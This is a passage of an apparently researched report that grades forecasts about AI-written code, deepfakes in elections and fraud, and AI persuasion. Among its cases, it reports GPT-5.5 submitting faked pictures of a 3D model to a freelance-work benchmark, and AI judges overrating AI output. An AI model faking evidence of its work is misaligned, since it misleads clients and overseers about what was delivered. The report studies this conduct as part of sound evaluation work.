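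Shykula and colleagues report the equal error rate, which fits this rule. It is a detector's error rate at the cutoff where it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The best detector's rate was 12.3% on the older face swaps and animated faces, which is low enough, but the best rate on the newly generated videos was 35.9%, which is far too high. Retraining would presumably lower that rate for some generators, and the rules allow a "reasonable period" to find or develop a method. The outcome may therefore depend on how long the creator is willing to wait for an updated detector.

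## When did AI-written code pass for a programmer's work?

By 2024, programmers reading short functions did no better than chance at identifying the ones ChatGPT had written. By August 2025, the best AI models could solve 70–75% of a standard set of real software problems well enough to pass automated tests, but project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. In November 2026, the best AI agent still matched professionals on fewer than half of a set of paid freelance projects.

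A fake photograph only has to look right. A program also has to do something, and anyone can run it to find out whether it does. Whether the code looks human matters to a teacher or a recruiter, but most clients don't mind who or what wrote it as long as it works and they can maintain it. Code can therefore meet three different thresholds:

- Readers and detectors can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.
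- It passes automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the results.
- A client accepts it as readily as a professional's work, or a maintainer does (one of the people who decide which changes go into a shared project).

### Quantity and quality

The best-known forecast about AI and code came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata, who collects AI predictions and grades them each year, judged this false for September 2025 "in the relevant sense". In reply, one commenter pointed out that a short script can produce any number of lines, and suggested counting the code that large technology companies actually adopt. Another comment linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic.

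Amodei seems to have been too early, but right about the direction. By June 2026 Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, described AI-generated code as becoming "the dominant path to production". (They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent.)

Even a correct forecast of how much code AI would write wouldn't show whether that code was as good as a programmer's. A company could get 90% of its code from AI even if its reviewers recognised that code at once and sent much of it back. It could also get very little of its code from AI because it hadn't adopted the technology, even if AI was as good as its best programmer. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, open-source developers in its early-2025 experiment worked more slowly when they used AI. Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding agents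 within 12 to 18 months has the same limitation, and only Meta has the figures to check whether it came true.

Other forecasters did predict quality. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a list of tasks for AI, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. "Bug-free" is stricter than passing tests, because tests catch only the faults somebody thought to check for. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and jessicata graded his prediction correct.

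In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have an AI that "codes like Taelin" by the end of 2025. He defined this as proving theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, as competently as he does. He was wrong, but his test was unusually clear. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt expected "world-class programmers" within one or two years but did not define a test.

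The scenario *AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. It gave a rough median date of 2028. This was a much more demanding standard than the one in the surveys of AI researchers, which had asked about writing a simple algorithm in concise, readable Python. None of these forecasts was about whether anyone could recognise AI code.

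### Who wrote this function?

In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), programmers judged whether functions were written by ChatGPT or a person, and were right 50% of the time. They mistook 58.9% of ChatGPT's functions for human work, which the paper interprets as a tendency to call code human. But they also attributed 41.6% of the human functions to ChatGPT, almost the same as the 41.1% of ChatGPT's functions they identified correctly. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 49.8%.

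Participants had theories about what to look for, such as long variable names and strict formatting, but these evidently didn't help. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) had a similar result with 20 people who each judged 20 pieces of Python code. They did slightly worse than guessing, although nine in ten had a master's degree or a doctorate and they had a median of five years' experience with Python.

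Teachers did far better with whole assignments. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024) asked three markers to judge which of 100 physics coding assignments were students' work and which involved AI. There were 50 of each, and the markers were right 85.3% of the time. An assignment contains much more evidence than a single function, and the markers presumably knew what students' work usually looks like. All three experiments used models that are now at least two years old, so they don't show how well people would do with current ones.

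Detectors for code are less reliable than the best detectors for prose. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in three programming languages, then tested them on a million samples that included other languages and other kinds of software. They scored the detectors by macro F1, which averages performance on human code and on AI code and runs from 0 to 1.

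| Test samples | Average macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar kind of software, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind of software, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind of software, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind of software, new language | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test, better than every detector. The scores reported for guessing imply that about 78% of the samples were human-written. A detector that labeled every sample as AI would then score 0.18, and six of the simpler detectors scored exactly that. So the detectors failed mainly by labeling human code as AI-written. Orel, Azizov and colleagues found human samples that every detector wrongly flagged, but no AI sample that all of them missed.

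Better training removes much of this problem. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector to give the same answer with or without names and other surface details in the code. It scored 0.993 on code like its training data and 0.845 on new languages and kinds of software.

Disguising AI-written code also gives only limited protection against detection. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) told some models to write like a human and trained others on 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers to prefer the human style. Most existing detectors were nearly useless against the disguised code, but a detector trained on a modest number of such samples could recognise it.

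Some differences between human and AI code show up only across many programs. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that AI code is simpler and more repetitive, often contains parts that do nothing, and has more high-severity security flaws. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that, in real projects, code likely to be AI-generated was structured similarly to human code but had more comments and less reuse across files. A reader who sees one function could easily miss these differences, though someone who maintains the code might notice them.

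### Passing the tests

The standard set of software problems mentioned above is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that a model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the human fix, then writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The patch must pass tests that failed before that fix, without breaking tests that already passed.

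OpenAI points out that these tests may wrongly reject a working patch, because programmers often wrote them to check one particular fix. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found them for only one problem in 27. Wrongly accepting a patch turned out to be a much bigger issue.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a first attempt to measure whether AI-written code passes for a programmer's work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 problems from two large open-source projects and passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed. None of the 15 was ready to use. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair one of them, compared with the average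 of 1.3 hours the original programmers took to do the tasks from scratch.

This study was small. Its reviewers were not maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the patches, which can change how people review code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes earlier research in which programmers who knew that code came from an AI assistant searched it harder.

### What maintainers would accept

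METR's second study fixed both problems. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. METR didn't tell them which patches were written by AI, although they may have recognised some.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a model's acceptance rate should be compared with 68% rather than 100%. METR therefore divided each model's rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%.

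After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human patches, and the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

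The comparison also probably favoured people in some ways. A human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again, but each model had a single attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models lacked the ability. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

Lu and colleagues built FrontierCode to measure acceptance without a maintainer having to read every patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and their grading criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on a newer version of the benchmark, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable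 5.2*.

Those scores don't measure how far the models are from human performance, because Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers, who might also fall well short of 100%. A language model also grades the code on some criteria, such as good design, and may make errors that a maintainer wouldn't.

### Clients and colleagues

In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work with a freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI took 240 real projects from freelancers on the site Upwork. The projects cover much more than code, with 23 fields that include web applications, architecture, animation and audio. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

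In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

Part of the rise came from better ways of running the agents. By July they worked in pairs, with one checking the other's output as a demanding client would and sending it back for corrections. METR's models lacked this sort of feedback. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. The 41.3% shows how often an agent with this kind of support can replace a freelancer, but it includes animation projects, where a failure is not evidence about code.

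The index also shows that the choice of judge matters even when the standard is clear. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

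Epoch AI used its own staff's work as the standard for 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

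A model can have a high average score without producing any acceptable work, because one serious omission is enough to make a piece of work unusable. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. A forecast that AI would match "a professional" at that task would be right only if the professional was a contractor rather than an employee.

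### Which threshold did the forecaster mean?

One FrontierCode task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. Opus 4.8's patch did well on two of the thresholds and failed the third. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the screen, as before. The program prints what it should, so a test of its output would pass. A hurried programmer might take the same shortcut, so it doesn't identify the author as an AI. But the patch fails the maintainer's criteria, because if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line of a long warning will go there.

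METR's results allow a rough estimate of how far the choice of grader can move a forecast date. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher on jessicata's list, expected horizons to double about every 170 days. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, so at that rate a forecast graded by maintainers would come true about 15 months later than the same forecast graded by tests.

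This estimate assumes that both horizons grow at the same speed, which METR's data can't confirm. The horizons are also uncertain, because most of the tasks were of similar length. Still, 15 months is longer than Amodei or Schrittwieser allowed for their forecasts in the table below to come true.

| Forecast | What it measures | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taelin, 2024: his company's AI codes like him by the end of 2025 | Machine-checked proofs | Wrong |
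| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of the code within six months | Quantity | Too early |
| Marcus, 2025: no system solves more than four of the agreed tasks that year | Several abilities, including bug-free code | Right |
| Schmidt, 2025: world-class AI programmers within one or two years | Not stated | Too vague to score |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025: models work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Not stated | Right if they only have to keep working, unsettled if maintainers must accept the result |
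| *AI 2027*, 2025: a superhuman coder, with a median of 2028 | Any task the best engineer does | Open |

Schrittwieser forecast how long AI could work, and in June 2026 Anthropic introduced Fable 5 for tasks that last days. But an agent can work for days and produce something that nobody accepts. *AI 2027* avoids most of this ambiguity by specifying which engineer the AI has to match. It doesn't specify who will compare their work, though, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that an AI judge could decide the AI has matched the engineer well before a human would.

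## Did convincing fakes deceive people in the ways forecast?

In politics, convincing fakes mostly did not deceive people in the ways forecast. Between 2018 and 2024 many people warned that fake recordings of candidates would disrupt elections, but nobody has yet shown that one changed a result. Criminals have used cloned voices and faces to steal tens of millions of dollars at a time, and people have used deepfakes for sexual abuse since the technology first appeared. People have also dismissed genuine recordings as fake, as some forecasters expected, though it is unclear how often.

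### A bet for cocktails

In June 2018, researchers bet on whether, by the end of the year, someone would make a deepfake about a political candidate that got more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The "yes" side would win Manhattans and the "no" side tiki drinks, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). Press coverage linked the bet to that autumn's US midterms, but a campaign anywhere in the world would have counted, according to the WIRED report quoted in Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018).

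No known video met the terms, so the "no" side won. Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, had asked that June, "Why haven't we seen it yet?" He said people could already simulate a president's voice and had obvious financial reasons to do so.

The bet had clearer terms than most forecasts about deepfakes, but it measured how many people a fake reached rather than how many it deceived, and two million people can watch a video without believing it. The "no" side would still have won if a fake had been so good that nobody ever exposed it.

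### The elections of 2020 and 2024

Experts were less worried about the 2020 US election. CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* reports that they thought a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote. They seem to have been right. A month before the election, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) reported that deceptive deepfakes hadn't arrived, because selective editing and outright lies worked well enough. Farid, the forensics expert, said that "the slingshot works", comparing a spliced video to a slingshot and a deepfake to a bazooka.

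The warnings for 2024 were much stronger. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* recounts warnings that AI tools would lead to a deluge of political deepfakes. In Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, a pair of essays from August 2024, Farid wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the election but that nobody knew how much. That forecast could hardly fail, since an effect of any size would fulfil it.

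The Manifold market *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* would resolve yes only if a deepfake meant to influence the US presidential election reached at least 100,000 voters and many people still believed it after journalists or others had conclusively debunked it. At one point before the vote, traders gave this a 26% chance.

The best-known audio fake of 2024 was too small to qualify. That January, New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The calls reached up to 20,000 people by one estimate and 25,000 by another. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1.

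Donald Trump's post of AI images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him must have reached far more than 100,000 voters. But a grader would still have had to decide whether "many people" went on believing that they did. The 26% forecast has a Brier score of 0.07 if the answer is no and 0.55 if it is yes.

Reviews after the vote found little sign that AI had changed any results. Tech Policy Press cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that it had. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Another researcher quoted by PolitiFact thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, a different harm from the one most people had predicted.

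The most suspicious case came earlier, in Slovakia, where a fake recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka discussing vote-rigging spread two days before the September 2023 election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that it would have won without the recording.

No systematic count of deepfakes in the November 2026 US midterms appears to exist yet, so 2024 remains the best test. In June 2026 forecasters gave a 79% chance that AI propaganda will "significantly" influence the 2028 presidential election, according to AI Digest. Unless the rules define "significantly", people may disagree about whether that forecast came true.

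### Seventy-eight cases

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every use of AI that WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They judged that 39 of the 78 were not intended to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out messages he typed.

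For each of the other 39, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. The estimates were never more than a few hundred dollars. One supposed AI video actually used a hired actor.

Fakes made without AI were also far more common than AI fakes. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election, found seven times as many. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

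Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were in effect grading their own forecast. Their cost estimates are fairly convincing, because anyone can check what an impersonator charges. The number of cases is weaker evidence, because WIRED could only record fakes that somebody had noticed. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023 and had 133 entries, would also miss any fake that everyone took for genuine.

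More recent fakes have often been about news events instead of candidates. Examples in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) include pictures of the Burj Khalifa on fire and of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, being led off a plane. The study also covers videos with suspected AI visuals (26 cases) or audio (21 cases). After a train attack in Huntingdon in 2025, AI tools from xAI and Google misidentified fake imagery as real images of the attack. People who use such tools to check a picture can therefore become more confident that a fake is real.

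### Ninety per cent of the internet

Some forecasts were about the amount of AI content. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) states that, according to experts, "as much as 90%" of online content may be synthetic by 2026, meaning generated or manipulated using AI. Its footnote cites a 2020 book by Nina Schick.

Schick's own versions of the claim were narrower than Europol's. Her article *We need to talk about data*, apparently from 2020, attributes to "some experts" the view that 90% of online video would be synthetic within five to seven years. In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2021), she gave the figure as up to 90% of audiovisual content by the end of the decade and called it "a really punchy stat". Europol's version covered far more than video, and its deadline was several years earlier than the one Schick gave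 in 2021.

Schick didn't name the experts. One may have been Victor Riparbelli, who runs Synthesia, an AI video company that Schick praised in the same answer. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting around 2020 that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. If he was one of her sources, a police agency was repeating a forecast that a businessman had made about his own market.

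Several groups have since tried to measure the share of AI content.

| What they counted | Share made or edited with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% |
| English-language web pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% |
| The same, published since ChatGPT's release (Bestvater and colleagues) | Over a third |
| New English-language articles, early 2025 to March 2026 (Graphite, reported by Axios) | About half |
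| Videos that TikTok shows to a new account (Kapwing) | 59% |

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of the share of web pages written by AI. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and two detectors, and corrects for the detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022 helped to estimate the false-alarm rate, because hardly any of them could be AI-written. The AI-written share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025 to August 2026. At that rate it would reach 90% in about 2034.

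In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure. This is surprising, because they used one of the same detectors and looked only at English, where Visokay and colleagues found more AI text than in other languages. However, they reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for texts it missed. The two teams may also have classified pages with some AI editing differently.

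The other figures are higher because they leave out old material. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) covers only new articles, and reports that the AI share levelled off in early 2025. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counts what TikTok shows to new users, and puts YouTube's share at a third of TikTok's. Its figures also depend on how Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, defines "slop".

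None of these shares is close to 90%. The forecast's wording, that "as much as 90%" "may" be synthetic, is compatible with any result, but as most readers would understand it, the forecast was wrong for text. Schick's original claim about video is harder to check, because a TikTok feed isn't a sample of all online video.

Even a correct forecast would have been little evidence of deception. About four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from sites with few important links to them, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. A business that uses a chatbot to write its web page isn't normally deceiving anyone. On the most widely linked sites, the AI share was 11.6%.

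### Fraud and sexual images

Early forecasts about fraud were cautious. Soon after the first cases became public, the Carnegie Endowment considered the financial threat low and found that leading experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow. In 2021 an FBI bulletin predicted that criminals would "almost certainly" use synthetic media to target victims, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Law Enforcement in the Era of Deepfakes*. The prediction was correct, but it was an easy one to make because some criminals had already done this.

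Europol describes a case in which criminals imitated a company executive's voice and got an employee to transfer $35 million. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, and there was little real interaction. The fake colleagues didn't have to hold a conversation, which synthetic voices and faces still struggled to do in later tests. They only had to look and sound right for a short time to someone who expected to see them. A forecast that tied the risk of fraud to AI passing a live video Turing test would have predicted that risk too late.

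These cases show that a single fake can be very costly, but not how common such frauds are. Loss figures can't fully measure that, because they depend on victims or investigators realising that a voice or face was synthetic. A victim who never learns that AI was involved will report an ordinary phone scam. Official figures will probably miss more of these losses as clones improve.

Sexual deepfakes came before the concern about deepfakes in elections. The word "deepfake" comes from the pseudonym of someone who put celebrities' faces on pornographic actors in December 2017, six months before the researchers made their bet. By December 2020 the company Sensity had found 85,047 deepfake videos online, and the number was doubling every six months, according to Europol.

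The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* reports a representative survey of 1,700 people. Five per cent said they had made a deepfake, and 34% of those had made a sexual or intimate one. That is about 1.7% of respondents, or 29 people, which is a small basis for an estimate. Some people may also not have admitted making one.

A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it shows even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so forecasts of when fakes would become convincing are a poor guide to that harm.

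### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Some forecasters worried less about people believing fakes than about people doubting genuine recordings. CNET called the existence of deepfakes a bigger threat to the 2020 election than any particular video. Schick made the same point to Wiblin and Harris in 2021, saying that a politician filmed taking a bribe could claim the video was fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

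Doubts about a video can also spread without anyone lying about it. At the end of 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon gave a New Year address while recovering from a stroke, and opponents suspected a deepfake because he looked odd. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Analysts who examined the video found no good evidence that anyone had altered it.

In the United States, police arrested a woman in March 2021 for allegedly sending deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. Prosecutors later said the police couldn't prove she had made the video, or even that it was fake, according to Police Chief Magazine.

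In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at MIT to test whether seeing AI video makes people doubt real footage. They divided 100 people into two groups. One group watched videos clearly identified as AI, and the other watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched more videos, all human-made. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt that these were authentic and less confidence in their own judgment.

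This suggests that labelling AI videos doesn't prevent them from reducing trust in real ones. But the study was small and measured what people reported soon after watching, so it can't show whether the doubt lasts a week or would lead a voter to reject genuine footage of a bribe. Some extra doubt may be reasonable for people who have just seen how realistic AI video can be.

People also doubted many genuine clips in the video experiments described earlier. But they had to judge each clip, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never wonder whether a clip is real.

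### Misplaced alarm or early warning?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the alarm about elections was misplaced. They argue that false political stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with the message and don't need a perfect video, so additional fakes compete for the same audience. On this view, the spread of a false story is limited by how many people want to believe it and how easily it can reach them, and AI removes neither limit. They point out that similar fears about retouched photographs led to a 1912 bill in the US Congress to ban editing people's pictures without their consent.

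They concede that this argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which voters already get as much misinformation as they want. It also doesn't apply to fraud, because a fraudster has to deceive only one person and can do it by phone. If the voice sounds right, the victim doesn't need to already want to believe the story.

Others think the harm was delayed or that researchers haven't counted it properly. Schick agreed in 2021 that crude fakes already worked, but she thought the main obstacle to deepfakes was technical and would soon disappear. Brookings thinks dismissing AI's effect on the 2024 elections is as premature as predicting disaster was, because there is too little data.

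Both sides can explain why so little happened in 2018 and 2020, when good deepfakes were hard to make. They disagree about what happens once anyone can make one, a point largely reached for short clips in late 2025. If demand is the limit, AI fakes should replace cruder ones, and people should see about as much misleading material as before. If technical difficulty was the limit, people should see more of it, and AI fakes should account for most of the increase.

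Researchers could test this with random samples of what people see. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes samples of posts on public-interest topics, weighted by how many people saw them and checked by professional fact-checkers. On TikTok, 25% contained false or misleading information, up from about 20% in the first round. That rise could come from AI or from falsehoods made without it. Recording in every round how each misleading post was made would help separate the two explanations.

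People also have to share a fake for it to spread widely, and convincing fakes may not make them more willing to share. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 people rated how likely they were to share short videos with family or friends. The average was only 2.4 on a scale from one to seven, though people who overestimated their accuracy gave higher ratings. The videos showed everyday scenes, so results might differ for political ones.

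A comparison of the two lists of election deepfakes from 2024 could show how many cases went uncounted. If the lists were independent, the share of one list that also appeared on the other would estimate how complete the other was. The total would be roughly

78 × 133 / (number of cases on both lists)

If the two lists shared 60 cases, the estimated total would be about 173 deepfakes, and if they shared 30, about 346. The real total would probably be higher, because both lists relied on cases that had attracted attention and the lists covered slightly different periods. A small overlap would still be strong evidence that the known cases are only a fraction of the total.

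Investigators could compare losses from scams that a cloned voice would help, such as calls from a supposed relative or boss, with losses from similar scams conducted only in writing. If losses from the voice scams grew much faster as cloning became cheap, that would be evidence that cloning did harm, even if no victim had recognised a clone.

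## What does the record imply for forecasting deception by AI systems?

Nobody can yet score most forecasts about deception by AI systems. The clearest result comes from persuasion experiments published in 2026, in which AI systems changed people's minds in text chats more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. There is little sign of similar influence outside experiments. The forecasts about fakes suggest how to ask better questions about deception, but they are only a partial guide because a language model, unlike a photograph, can adapt to the person checking it.

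Deception-relevant capabilities are those that would help an AI system, or someone using it, make people believe something false. They include impersonating someone, persuading people, making false statements because they serve a goal, and passing off poor work as an honest effort. Persuasion can be honest, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes it, as giving people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. But a system that is good at persuasion may also be good at manipulation if its listeners can't tell true reasons from false ones.

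### Altman's forecast

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", but he gave no date for either. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

As late as 2025, a review of seven studies found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The best evidence since then comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

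The researchers gave the human experts considerable help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
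| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the best individual among the workers, tournament performers and debaters had an estimated effect four points below the AI's average.

Most of the debaters came back for a second round after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

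The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at the same length and speed as the debaters. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the AI tied with the coached group and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

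An AI that out-persuades people through the volume of what it writes is arguably superhuman in text chats, where chatbots can write that fast. But it might lose much of its lead in speech, where neither side can usefully talk faster than the listener can follow. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets a much higher standard, under which a superhuman persuader would have to be clearly better than the best humans in several important ways, including winning mass audiences and building relationships as well as arguing. Linch puts current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional.

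Altman's prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence therefore looks right in its order for text chats, but remains unsettled for persuasion in general. Nobody can judge the "well before" part until AI is superhuman at general intelligence too. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). The experiments provide little evidence about accidental persuasion because the researchers told each system to persuade.

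### A question that lost its judge

A survey that closed in January 2025 asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of that year, a model that scored "High" or above for persuasion risk before safeguards. At the time, OpenAI rated its models from Low to Critical in four areas, including persuasion, where its o1-preview model had scored Medium. The median answer from the survey's 421 respondents was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The combined answer from eight forecasters on Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* was also 40%.

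In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, who ran the survey, therefore announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that the question would not be resolved. The forecast's Brier score would have been 0.36 if OpenAI had reported a High score and 0.16 if it had kept the category without reporting one.

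The other three risk questions were resolved, all as yes. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown) and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

### Forecasts with a number to follow

The same respondents did better on benchmarks. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were less accurate on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI suspects that some of them overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish a high hacking score. Forecasters of deception also have to guess what companies will publish, since a company may not want to advertise that its model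 deceives well. They also have less of a trend to follow, because researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking, according to Linch.

Even a well-measured trend can move faster than experts expect, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) illustrates. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's time horizon usually requires only 50% success. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at the 80% level. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 3 among the public.

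On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months. With the rest of the year left, all three medians were almost certainly too low.

The experts' answers also fit together poorly. If the growth they expected in 2026 continued, AI would manage eight-hour tasks by autumn 2027, but their median date for that was 2030. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was closer to their own projected trend.

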